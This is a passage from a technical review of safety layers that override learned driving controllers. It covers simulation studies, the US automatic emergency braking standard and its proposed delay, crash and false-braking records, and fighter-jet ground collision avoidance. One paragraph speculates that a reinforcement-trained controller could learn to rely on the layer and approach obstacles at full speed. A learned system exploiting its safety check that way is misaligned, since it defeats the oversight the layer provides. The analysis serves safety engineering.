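| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, but the planner alone had collided about every 11 miles, and with the layer it still collided about every 220 miles. Braking accounts for only part of the improvement. The planner tended to cut corners, and paths that left the road were among the main reasons the layer intervened. Coming within 5 cm of the road's edge counted as a collision, and a layer that only compares the gap ahead with the stopping distance would not have prevented collisions of that kind.

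Close calls, which included any TTC below 1.5 s or headway below 1 s, fell by only 40 per cent, even though the layer checked both measures. Some of the prevented collisions may have become close calls.

The team also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with a human ready to take over. The drive shows that the system can run on a real car, but it gives little evidence about the collision rate. A car that collided at the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles would have about an even chance of covering that distance without a collision.

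A more recent experiment, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), put a layer beneath TransFuser v6, a learned driver that turns camera, lidar and radar data directly into driving commands. The network was left unchanged, and the layer added five rules covering obstacles on the planned path, pedestrians, red lights, the speed limit and steering at speed. Each rule limits either steering or throttle and braking. If the network's command breaks a limit, the layer substitutes the nearest command that complies. For example, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), the network might command 0.5 when the obstacle rule, which uses an RSS-style distance, allows at most −0.3. The car then brakes at −0.3 and keeps the network's steering.

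They tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 short routes in CARLA, each with a hazard. Every route has a familiar version and one in which the hazard involves unfamiliar objects or layouts. With three runs per route, the guard raised the success rate on the unfamiliar versions from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent. The 15 per cent improvement they report is the relative change. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent.

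Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent, or from about 14 to 10 in 300 runs, which could easily be chance. The success rate without the guard comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences between the test set-ups may also explain some of the improvement. One illustrated case does show the kind of error that a braking layer is meant to correct. The learned driver accelerated towards a painted wall that it had misclassified as open road, and the guard intervened because the radar had detected something solid.

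### The cost in progress

The layer in *SafetyNet* made the ride smoother by rejecting paths with abrupt changes in speed, but it also increased slow driving by about 30 per cent. Per 1,000 miles, the car had 87 fewer collisions and 63 more episodes of driving much more slowly than the human had. In San Francisco the layer was in control for 7.9 per cent of the time, or nearly five minutes in every hour. That is far too often for a last-resort brake. The layer was in effect a second planner that took over whenever the first produced a poor path.

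With the guard added to TransFuser v6, the car drove too slowly on 92 per cent of unfamiliar routes, up from 72 per cent, and 5 to 8 per cent more routes ran out of time. In one case the learned driver planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car, which stayed stopped until time ran out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that the guard can block a command but cannot supply a path when the planner fails to find one.

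Their claim that the guard preserves the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, holds only for the unfamiliar routes. On the familiar ones, the score fell from 90.2 to 86.7 and the success rate from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. On Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA routes, the success rate fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent.

Whether the guard helps overall therefore depends on how often the car meets something unfamiliar. The guard raises the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on unfamiliar routes and lowers it by 1.0 on familiar ones, so it improves the overall rate if more than about 9 per cent of routes are unfamiliar. With the larger loss from Bench2Drive, the threshold is 28 per cent. This calculation understates the guard's benefit by treating a timeout as being as bad as a crash, although a car stuck in a live traffic lane is also a hazard.

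The downside also grows with speed. Musau and colleagues tested four learned controllers on their simulated racing car, with six traffic cones placed randomly on the track. None of the controllers had met cones in training. The table shows the average share of time that each controller kept control.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, trained by imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
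| Lidar network, trained by imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Lidar network, trained by reinforcement | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Simple linear rule, trained by reinforcement | 67% | 46% | 27% |

The lidar network trained by reinforcement learning kept control for only 11 per cent of the time at 1 m/s, even on the empty track. It had been rewarded for progress around the track, so it took bends aggressively and the layer kept rejecting its commands. Because the fallback drove for most of the lap, the experiment was largely a test of the fallback. There were 93 collisions in 1,440 runs, but the results include no runs without the layer, so they do not show how many crashes it prevented.

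### Rules written from observed failures

Designers can easily fit a layer to the scenes they will later test it on. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, studied a network that parks a car in CARLA using four cameras. They examined its failures in one car park and wrote rules to correct them. The rules cap the speed at 7.5 km/h, apply the brakes once the car is in line with its slot, and add throttle if the car stalls for about two seconds. If the car reaches the edge of the car park, the rules stop it and reverse it for 2.5 seconds. They contain 16 hand-set values and rely on the simulator's coordinates for the car and the slot.

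With the rules, successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384. Most of the improvement had nothing to do with collisions:

| Outcome | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Parked successfully | 327 | 375 |
| Ran out of time | 29 | 3 |
| Collided | 11 | 4 |
| Other failures, such as leaving the car park | 17 | 2 |

Although the test slots were new to the network, the people who wrote the rules already knew them. The failures that the rules were meant to correct had occurred at four of these slots, and the success rate rose at all four. The 384 attempts were also four repetitions of 96 combinations of slot and starting position, all in the same car park. Gao and colleagues state that the results do not establish that the rules would work elsewhere.

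Their supervisor isn't a braking layer in the usual sense either, because it never measures the distance to an obstacle. They list the lack of a proximity-triggered stop as a limitation. The speed cap does resemble one function of a braking layer, but it slows parking. Raising the cap to 12.5 km/h shortened the average parking time from 21.3 to 18.4 seconds but lowered the success rate from 97.7 to 94.0 per cent. Lowering it to 5 km/h added about four seconds without improving the success rate.

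Other researchers also adjusted their layers after seeing results. Kuutti and colleagues tuned their cage's thresholds to avoid collisions with few interventions, and Musau and colleagues eliminated one group of crashes by extending their layer's look-ahead. Such changes are normal in development, but the adjusted layer then needs testing on new scenes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say they did not tune their guard to Fail2Drive, which makes their result more persuasive than the parking result, even though the gain was smaller.

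### Limits that adapt to the road surface

Koopman and colleagues proposed that a car should match its assumptions about grip to the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images.

Every two seconds, the model uses a front-camera image to classify the road as dry, wet or snowy, and to identify the weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table converts the road surface into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the other labels into a visibility score. An RSS formula uses the friction coefficient to limit the braking it assumes, and adds distance when visibility is poor. The limits also require braking and cornering to share the available grip.

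The controller that drives within these limits uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best short sequence of commands from a model of the car's motion. Because this controller is not learned, the experiment tests the limits but not their effect on a learned driver.

In the main test, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. With limits fixed for a dry road and good visibility, the controller succeeded in all 18 runs on a dry road, 17 of 18 on a wet one and 9 of 18 on snow. With adaptive limits it succeeded every time. The fixed limits usually left enough room to stop, and most failures on snow happened because the car slid out of its lane. On snow with no other vehicle ahead, the adaptive limits raised the number of successful runs from 6 to 18 out of 18. The average speed was 44 km/h, compared with 59 km/h on the dry road.

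The snow in these tests was easy to recognise because the researchers laid a snow texture over the simulated road and reduced the friction to match, so each appearance had one correct friction value. The model learned from the same simulator and identified the surface correctly in 99.4 per cent of its test images. On a real road, ice can look like wet or even dry asphalt. If the model mistook a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2 for a dry road, a car at 20 m/s with a half-second delay would brake too late for a stationary obstacle and hit it at about 17 m/s.

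The model takes about 1.2 seconds to process an image, so the limits can take up to 3.2 seconds to change after the scene does. At 90 km/h the car covers 80 m in that time, although the camera can often see the new surface before the car reaches it.

In this design, the limits for a dry road in clear daylight are the loosest possible, so a wrong answer from the model can never make the car less cautious than it would be with those limits fixed. It can still make the car less cautious than it would be under a layer that always assumes a wet road. A designer who replaces such a layer with an adaptive one is relying on the model to recognise danger. The layer then depends on scene understanding again, but for a much narrower question than what the obstacle is.

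### How early TTC warns

A braking layer needs enough warning to stop. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, compared TTC with their own measure of risk, the Safety-Threat Indicator, which estimates how much room a car has left to escape. Their program works out where the car could go over the next few seconds, by accelerating, braking or steering, without hitting anything. It then repeats the calculation with the other vehicles removed. The indicator is the share of the room that the other vehicles take away:

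indicator = (room without other vehicles − room with them) / room without other vehicles

If the car could reach 200 units of space on an empty road but only 50 in traffic, the indicator is 0.75. A value of 1 means the car has no escape route left.

The researchers generated 4,810 dangerous situations in CARLA for a learned driver called Learning by Cheating. For the runs that ended in a crash, they measured lead time, the unbroken period before impact in which a measure showed any risk.

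| Type of crash | TTC | Safety-Threat Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Car from behind overtakes and cuts in | 0.00 s | 2.94 s |
| Car ahead in the next lane cuts in | 0.00 s | 8.37 s |
| Car ahead slows to a stop | 3.30 s | 2.22 s |
| Car behind runs into the learned driver's car | 0.02 s | 1.23 s |
| Average | 0.83 s | 3.69 s |

When a car ahead slowed, the situation a braking layer is mainly designed for, TTC gave over a second more warning than the indicator, despite its poor averages. TTC scored zero for the cut-ins because the researchers applied it only to vehicles in the car's path. This is a weakness, since a layer that uses TTC this way cannot respond until the other car has started to move across. The low score for rear impacts matters less, because braking would not prevent them.

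The comparison also favored the indicator because the researchers calculated it from the paths that the other vehicles later took, information that no real car could have. The indicator could therefore register a cut-in before the other driver had begun to turn. The 8.37 s result for one type of cut-in accounts for more than half of the indicator's total.

Lead time also doesn't account for false alarms. A measure that always showed a slight risk would have the longest possible lead time but be useless for deciding when to brake. When the car ahead slowed down, TTC fell in much the same way whether or not the run ended in a crash. The indicator distinguished crashes from safe runs better, though it also rose in some safe runs. A fairer test would set both measures to produce the same number of false activations and then compare their lead times.

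Cui and colleagues also ran a test without the true future paths. They used reinforcement learning and the indicator to train a second controller that could override the learned driver by braking or accelerating. During training and testing, the indicator used predicted paths in which other vehicles held their speed and rate of turn. The second controller prevented 67.8 per cent of the learned driver's crashes on average, while a TTC-based collision avoidance system prevented 30.7 per cent.

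This is better evidence that looking beyond the car's own path helps. However, the new controller had trained on one example of each type of situation in the test. Of the 1,577 crashes the learned driver had on its own, 770 were rear impacts, where accelerating can help but braking cannot. The controller is also a neural network that works from camera images, so a designer who replaced a braking layer with it would have to verify a second learned controller.

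### Which crashes were avoidable

Some simulated hazards appear so close to the car that no brakes could prevent a crash. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan and colleagues use a no-delay braking check to separate these cases from crashes that count against the driving software. The check assumes an ideal car, so if it classes a crash as unavoidable by braking, no real car with the same brakes could avoid it by braking either. But a real car might still crash in a case where the check finds that braking would work, so to judge a particular braking layer, an engineer would have to add that layer's delay to the calculation.

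Separating avoidable from unavoidable crashes can change a result considerably. In an invented example, a learned controller crashes 100 times without the layer, 40 of those crashes are unavoidable, and adding the layer prevents 45. The layer therefore prevents 45 per cent of all crashes but 75 per cent of the avoidable ones. For the 40 unavoidable crashes, the useful measure is how much the layer reduces the impact speed.

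Prebet and colleagues started their simulated runs only from positions where a collision was avoidable. The collision counts for *SafetyNet* and the guard on TransFuser v6 do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, so some of the remaining crashes may have been impossible for any layer to prevent. The counts also give a low-speed touch and a high-speed impact equal weight, so they do not show whether a layer made crashes less severe.

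### What the simulations left out

The layers in these experiments had better information than a real vehicle would have, or shared their information with the controller they were supposed to check.

| Experiment | Where the layer's inputs came from | Did the learned controller use the same source? |
|---|---|---|
| Kuutti and colleagues | Gap and speeds from the simulator | Yes |
| Vitelli and colleagues | Tracked road users, map and predictions | Yes, except for the predictions |
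| Musau and colleagues | Known positions of walls and cones | No, it used a camera or lidar |
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | The learned driver's detections and planned path, plus radar | Mostly |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulator coordinates | Only in part, as it relied mainly on cameras |

Tests with perfect inputs don't show the missed obstacles and false activations that imperfect sensing can cause. The safety cage never braked unnecessarily for the larger network, but it had no steam, road signs or sensor noise to react to. The test was also short. Even with no interventions in ten hours, the true rate could be as high as about one every three hours, at 95 per cent confidence.

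Perception errors can also go unnoticed when the learned driver and the safety layer share inputs. The scenes in *SafetyNet* came from the output of a real car's perception system, so they contained only the road users that the system had detected. A pedestrian it missed during the recording would be absent from the simulation, and a collision with them could not be counted. The guard on TransFuser v6 can use radar when the network fails to recognise an obstacle. But it checks only a corridor around the network's planned path, and narrows that corridor when the path appears to go around the obstacle, so a bad plan can weaken the check. Bansal and colleagues tested for this kind of failure more directly by deliberately making their learned driver miss an obstacle.

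Simulated tyres and brakes can make a layer look better or worse than it is. Musau and colleagues found that friction differed between their simulator and the physical car, so a one-second look-ahead that was too short in simulation was long enough on the real track. Prebet and colleagues traced more than 200 crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps. The layer's braking rule was not at fault in either case. A simulator with too much grip would produce the opposite error, hiding crashes that a real car would have.

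The behaviour of other road users can also bias the results in either direction. In *SafetyNet* they could change speed to avoid a collision but always stayed on their recorded paths. A driver behind would try to slow down even when the layer braked for no reason, which makes false activations look less dangerous than they are. But nobody could swerve to make room, as a real driver might, which can bias the results the other way. In the safety cage experiment, the car ahead made random manoeuvres regardless of what the follower did.

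### Training with the layer in place

A layer's interventions show where the learned controller made mistakes, so engineers can use them as training data. Kuutti and colleagues added the cage's corrections to the small network's original training data and trained the network further. In another ten hours of driving, interventions fell from 360 to 198, and the smallest gap to the car ahead grew from 7.3 to 13.1 m. There were no crashes in either test because the cage was active in both.

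This is thin evidence that a controller can learn from the layer. The network also received 100,000 extra training steps, and the researchers did not train a second copy for the same time without the corrections. The car ahead behaved randomly, so one ten-hour test may have been easier than the other. Most importantly, they did not test the retrained network with the cage switched off, the only way to find out whether it had become a safer driver by itself.

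The opposite could happen if a controller learns by reinforcement while the layer protects it. A dangerous command then leads to a firm stop instead of a crash, so the controller may learn to approach obstacles at full speed and leave the braking to the layer. A penalty for each intervention would discourage this, and the time lost by stopping might too. The safety cage experiment avoided the problem because the network learned to copy the cage's braking.

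None of these experiments tested whether a controller comes to rely on its layer. Musau and colleagues trained their controllers without a backup, and the guard on TransFuser v6 and the parking supervisor were added to networks that the researchers left unchanged. The racing results show the drawback of training controllers without the backup, since the most aggressive controller was overruled most of the time.

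The evidence that developers may rely on the layer is clearer. Vitelli and colleagues found that collisions stayed close to zero with the layer even when the planner had learned from less than 50 hours of driving. They conclude that their method makes it safe to deploy "even immature" planners, which would speed up development. Kuutti and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers could relax the validation requirements for the network if they can validate the cage to a high standard. But if a layer prevents 95 per cent of a planner's collisions, a planner that makes twice as many dangerous mistakes will still have twice as many collisions. A developer who accepts a weaker planner because of the layer therefore gives up some of the safety the layer added.

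## Track tests and accident records of automatic emergency systems

Nearly all the field evidence about last-line braking comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars with human drivers. Some of it also applies to learned controllers, because the tyres and brakes are the same. If a production car stops for a stationary target on a test track, the same hardware could do so beneath a learned controller if the braking command came equally early.

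The crash statistics apply less well to learned controllers. AEB helps most when a driver looks away or reacts late, and those lapses have little to do with what the car's sensors can detect. A learned controller uses similar sensors, so it may miss the same obstacles as the braking layer. If a layer detected 90 per cent of all obstacles but only half of those the learned controller misses (invented figures), it would respond to about 90 per cent of a human driver's lapses but only half of the learned controller's. Drivers also hear a warning before AEB brakes, and the crash reductions attributed to AEB include collisions that drivers avoided after the warning.

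The US regulator NHTSA plans to keep the existing limits on stopping distance for driverless cars. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the proposal would measure the distance from the moment the driving system transmits its electronic braking command. The test would cover the brakes but not the time the system takes to detect an obstacle and decide to brake. At 62 mph, each tenth of a second of that time adds 2.8 m to the distance the car travels before stopping.

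### What the US standard requires

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. The agency restated the requirements that November in its reply to automakers' petitions (NHTSA, 2024). AEB must operate at speeds from about 6 to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and from about 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), the car must avoid touching the target. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the system must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

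At 62 mph a car travels at 27.7 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 8 m/s², it covers 8.3 m before the brakes act and 48 m while braking, so the layer must trigger about 56 m from a stationary vehicle, at a time-to-collision of 2.0 s. These values are favourable, and with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the distance would be 69 m.

The 56 m figure is based on the car doing all the braking itself. But in the stopped-vehicle tests above 50 mph, a robot also presses the brake pedal, imitating a driver who reacts to the warning but brakes too gently. A learned controller that has missed the obstacle would not add that braking, so those runs do not show that AEB alone can stop the car from 62 mph.

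From 62 to 90 mph, the standard requires the system to brake but not to prevent contact, and it sets no limit on the impact speed. At 90 mph, the car would need 113 m to stop with the same delay and brakes. If the system triggered 56 m from a stationary vehicle, the car would hit it at about 67 mph, with 56 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

In another test, both cars travel at 50 mph, 12 to 40 m apart, and the one ahead brakes. If it brakes at 0.5 g and the follower can brake at 8 m/s², the follower must reach full braking within 1.4 s at a 12 m gap, or 2.7 s at 40 m, to avoid a collision. With a response delay of 0.3 s, the emergency layer must trigger braking within 1.1 s of the leader starting to brake at the 12 m gap. TTC has fallen only to about 1.7 s by then, so a layer with a fixed threshold of 1.5 s would trigger too late.

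NHTSA does not prescribe when or how hard a system must brake. A manufacturer could meet the no-contact requirement by braking hard at 56 m, or more gently from farther away. Braking at 4 m/s², for example, would require a trigger at about 104 m, when the TTC is still 3.8 s. Triggering that early would cause more unnecessary braking.

The standard also includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either. These are sensible cases, but they cannot measure how often a system brakes unnecessarily. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system does so less than once per 100,000 km, a tester would need about 300,000 km of driving without a false activation.

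A car must detect faults in its automatic emergency braking, including a blocked sensor, and alert the driver if performance falls below the standard. A driverless car has no driver to alert, so its braking layer would have to report the fault to the learned controller, which would need to slow or stop the car.

### What cars have achieved on the track

One of the model-year 2023 cars NHTSA tested avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest test. That car cost less than the market average. None of the cars in the agency's 2020 research had met all the requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the automakers' trade group, objected that one car's occasional success does not show that the whole fleet can comply. NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, and that none of these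 cars had been built to meet this standard.

Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gave more encouraging results. When test vehicles approached a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph, the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10 per cent in model year 2023 to 56 per cent in model year 2024. These results do not show whether cars can pass at 62 mph. With the delay and braking rate used earlier, a car needs about 29 m to stop from 43.5 mph and 56 m from 62 mph, so its system must command braking at almost twice the distance.

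The automakers also disputed how NHTSA should score the tests, asking it to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. For a car braking at 8 m/s², this would reduce the braking distance needed by only about half a metre, and it would permit a low-speed impact with a pedestrian. NHTSA refused because it considered avoiding contact practicable and found that it met the need for safety.

The automakers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five of seven runs. That would be a weak test of a safety layer, because a car that hit the target in 20 per cent of runs would still pass about 85 per cent of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only 21 per cent of the time. NHTSA kept the stricter rule of no contact in all seven runs, although even that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

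The automakers had a better point about variation between runs. In NHTSA research with three cars at 10 to 25 mph, the TTC at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 s. A car at 25 mph covers 1.7 m in that time. If its braking was timed to stop it exactly at the target but began 0.15 s late, it would hit the target at about 5 m/s, or 12 mph. Manufacturers therefore have to make their systems brake earlier than the calculation requires, which makes braking for something harmless more likely. NHTSA answered that manufacturers control this variation and know from the test's fixed conditions what to design for.

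Darkness impairs pedestrian detection more than speed does, and the pedestrian's clothing can also matter a great deal. In IIHS tests published in January 2025, three small SUVs drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road at night. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The CR-V did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. A car travelling at 25 mph needs only about 11 m to stop, so braking distance does not explain the collisions. A purely geometric layer with a working range sensor would not depend on how a person looks in a camera image, though production automatic emergency braking often does.

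### The proposal to delay the deadline

Most manufacturers have to comply with FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers by 1 September 2030. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both dates back two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests from the agency's new-car rating programme, in which model-year 2025 vehicles had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell whether most cars narrowly missed the standard or fell far short of it.

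NHTSA has changed its assessment of AEB. When it announced the rule in 2024, a senior official called the technology "mature enough to require it in all new cars and light trucks". In 2026 the agency's administrator said that it "has not progressed as much as expected". Both statements could be true if carmakers improved their systems more slowly than NHTSA had predicted, but the published track results before 2025 pointed towards rapid progress. *NHTSA*, an article in the truck drivers' magazine Land Line, quotes the formal notice, in which the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be barred from selling them.

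The new dates are still only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency published the proposed rule under docket NHTSA-2026-2476, with a comment period of 60 days from publication in the Federal Register. However, NHTSA's own announcement has "Extends" in its headline, and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the change as complete, as does Land Line. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add procedures for checking that a car detects AEB faults. NHTSA is asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the details of the standard could change too.

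Automakers want changes to the standard as well as a delay. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the standard, and the court put the case on hold the following month. The Alliance considers the requirement to stop from 62 mph unrealistic, according to Boursorama's French translation of a Reuters report, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Its president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but argued that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably, and that manufacturers might withdraw some models.

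The concern about unpredictable braking has some basis in physics. At 62 mph, a car stopping by itself must start braking 56 m from a stationary vehicle. A driver who can move 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² needs only about 28 m to clear an obstacle that does not fill the lane. Between those distances, the car may brake before a driver who intends to steer around the obstacle has done so. How often this would happen depends on traffic and on how well the system predicts the driver's intention. Supporting the Alliance's claim would require data on both.

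Safety groups, including the National Consumers League (2026), oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that about 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. But the 90 per cent figure does not show that carmakers are close to meeting the standard. Consumer Reports, which supports the rule, says that performance varies widely and that many systems do not work reliably at higher speeds or protect pedestrians at night.

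NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If no car met the standard before its deadline, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, spread over the working lives of the cars built in those two years. The actual numbers would be lower because carmakers will improve some models anyway. The agency's rating programme could encourage this, but NHTSA (2025) has also postponed planned additions to it by a year, to model year 2027.

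### What crash records show

The largest US study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and automakers pool data through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It combines automakers' records of which cars have AEB with state police records of which cars crashed. The January 2025 results covered model years 2015 to 2023, with about 98 million vehicles and 21 million crashes in 16 states. AEB reduced collisions with the car ahead by 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. Newer cars with AEB would therefore have about 11 per cent fewer of these crashes than older cars with AEB in the same conditions.

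PARTS also found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 per cent. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), an earlier IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, examined nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes and found a reduction of 25 to 27 per cent. The two studies covered different vehicles and counted different victims, so the gap does not mean that the technology got worse. Both estimates are also less precise than those for rear-end crashes, because pedestrian crashes are much rarer.

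Cicchino found that crashes fell by about a third in daylight and by a similar amount at night under street lighting. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. These conditions also make a braking layer's task harder, because visibility is poor, stopping distances are longer or the path is curved.

Rear-end crashes show a similar pattern. Cicchino and Zuby, in *Characteristics of rear-end crashes involving passenger vehicles with automatic emergency braking* (2019), studied the crashes that AEB had failed to prevent. These happened more often than crashes of unequipped cars on snow or ice, on roads with limits of 70 mph or more, or while one of the vehicles was turning. The vehicle ahead was also more often not an ordinary car. About 25 per cent of the equipped cars' crashes had at least one of these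 features, compared with 16 per cent of the unequipped cars' crashes.

Production AEB performs differently depending on the kind of vehicle ahead, which should have little effect on a layer that measures only distance and closing speed. Later IIHS research found that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53 per cent, with motorcycles by 41 per cent, and with medium or heavy trucks by 38 per cent. Some of the difference may come from how these vehicles move or where they travel, but it is also consistent with systems that recognise ordinary cars best.

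### Why the percentages are uncertain

Researchers usually cannot assign AEB to cars at random, and cars with AEB differ from cars without it in other ways. They are newer and may have better headlights or tyres. When AEB was an optional extra, its buyers may have been more careful drivers. Carmakers also often fit it together with other safety features, so the effect of the whole package can be mistaken for the effect of AEB.

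Another problem is that police records don't cover journeys without a crash, so they don't show how far cars were driven. PARTS uses quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes that the system should prevent with a control group of crashes that it should not affect. The control group could be crashes in which the car is hit from behind. In an invented example, cars without AEB hit the car ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the car ahead 500 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. Because both groups have the same number of control crashes, the method treats their exposure as similar and estimates that AEB reduces crashes into the car ahead by 50 per cent.

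Quasi-induced exposure works only if AEB does not affect the control crashes. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Cicchino avoided the need for control crashes by comparing crashes per year of insurance in 22 states. Cars with warning and AEB hit the vehicle ahead half as often, but were hit from behind 20 per cent more often. If the equipped cars in the invented example were hit 1,200 times instead of 1,000 because of their braking, quasi-induced exposure would give a 58 per cent reduction instead of the true 50 per cent.

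AEB can also lower the number of recorded crashes by making them less severe. If a car brakes late and touches the one ahead at walking pace, the drivers may not call the police, and the crash is missing from the data. That is still a useful result, because nobody is likely to be hurt, but AEB then appears to have prevented a crash that it only made milder. Conversely, some drivers of equipped cars had switched AEB off, which makes the system look less effective than it is when running.

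These biases limit the accuracy of any single percentage, but differences between drivers are unlikely to explain the whole reduction in rear-end crashes. Studies using two methods and covering several generations of cars found reductions of about half, while the first IIHS study found a smaller reduction, 27 per cent, for cars that only warned the driver. The difference suggests that automatic braking accounts for much of the reduction. The evidence for the pedestrian estimates is weaker because they vary more and depend heavily on lighting.

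None of this gives an upper limit on the crashes that remain. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without AEB, 80 on dry roads at moderate speed and 20 on ice or at high speed. A system that prevents 50 of the first group and none of the second reduces crashes by 50 per cent, but it would be of almost no benefit to a learned controller that makes most of its mistakes on ice. By contrast, the proofs for RSS give the conditions in which no collision can occur, but not how often real driving meets them.

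The number of crashes that remain also depends on how often the learned controller makes dangerous mistakes, which a developer has to measure separately.

### False activations on the road

Regulators learn about false activations mainly from complaints, and most people who experience one brief false stop probably never report it. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 owners had complained of unexpected braking. The same month it opened one into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, which had drawn 354 complaints over nine months. The complaint rates, roughly one per 6,100 vehicles for Honda and one per 1,200 for Tesla, are not comparable because many of the Tesla complaints concerned cars using driver-assistance features, and because owners complain more when a problem is in the news.

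Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars in 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and braking. The company traced the problem to a lost connection between two on-board chips, which made its neural networks run irregularly and misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The braking logic then acted on the wrong closing speeds. A braking layer with its own sensor and processor would not share that fault, though it could have others.

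NHTSA opened an inquiry into certain Freightliner heavy trucks in May 2023. Land Line reports that the agency had 18 complaints of automatic braking "without an actual roadway obstacle" and that the inquiry remained active in November 2026. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane, which is especially dangerous because the driver behind may have no reason to expect it. Land Line also mentions a recent AEB recall by Paccar, another truck manufacturer.

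When US regulators sought comments on requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) in heavy trucks, many truck drivers described false activations caused by overpass shadows or by guardrails on bends. The guardrail cases are consistent with a layer that checks only the area straight ahead. A shadow has no depth, so lidar or radar would not mistake it for a solid object, but a camera-based system might. The drivers' accounts do not include the sensor logs an investigator would need to confirm either cause.

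Eighteen complaints are almost no evidence of how often the trucks brake for no reason. To calculate a rate, an investigator would also need the distance driven and a record of every activation, including those that the driver overrode or did not notice. The operator of an automated fleet could supply this more easily than private owners can, by saving the sensor data from every intervention and checking whether there was anything to hit. The 20 per cent rise in being hit from behind gives some idea of the possible harm, but it may include crashes caused by braking for real obstacles.

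### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which it began installing on operational F-16s in 2014, is a closer counterpart to a last-line layer. It is designed to keep pilots from flying into the ground after they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate on a target. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

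The calculation resembles the one for stopping distance. An aircraft diving at angle γ loses height during the delay before the pull-up and then along a curve of radius r. If the pull-up provides a net acceleration a towards the centre of that curve, then r = v²/a and the height lost is approximately:

h = vρ sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

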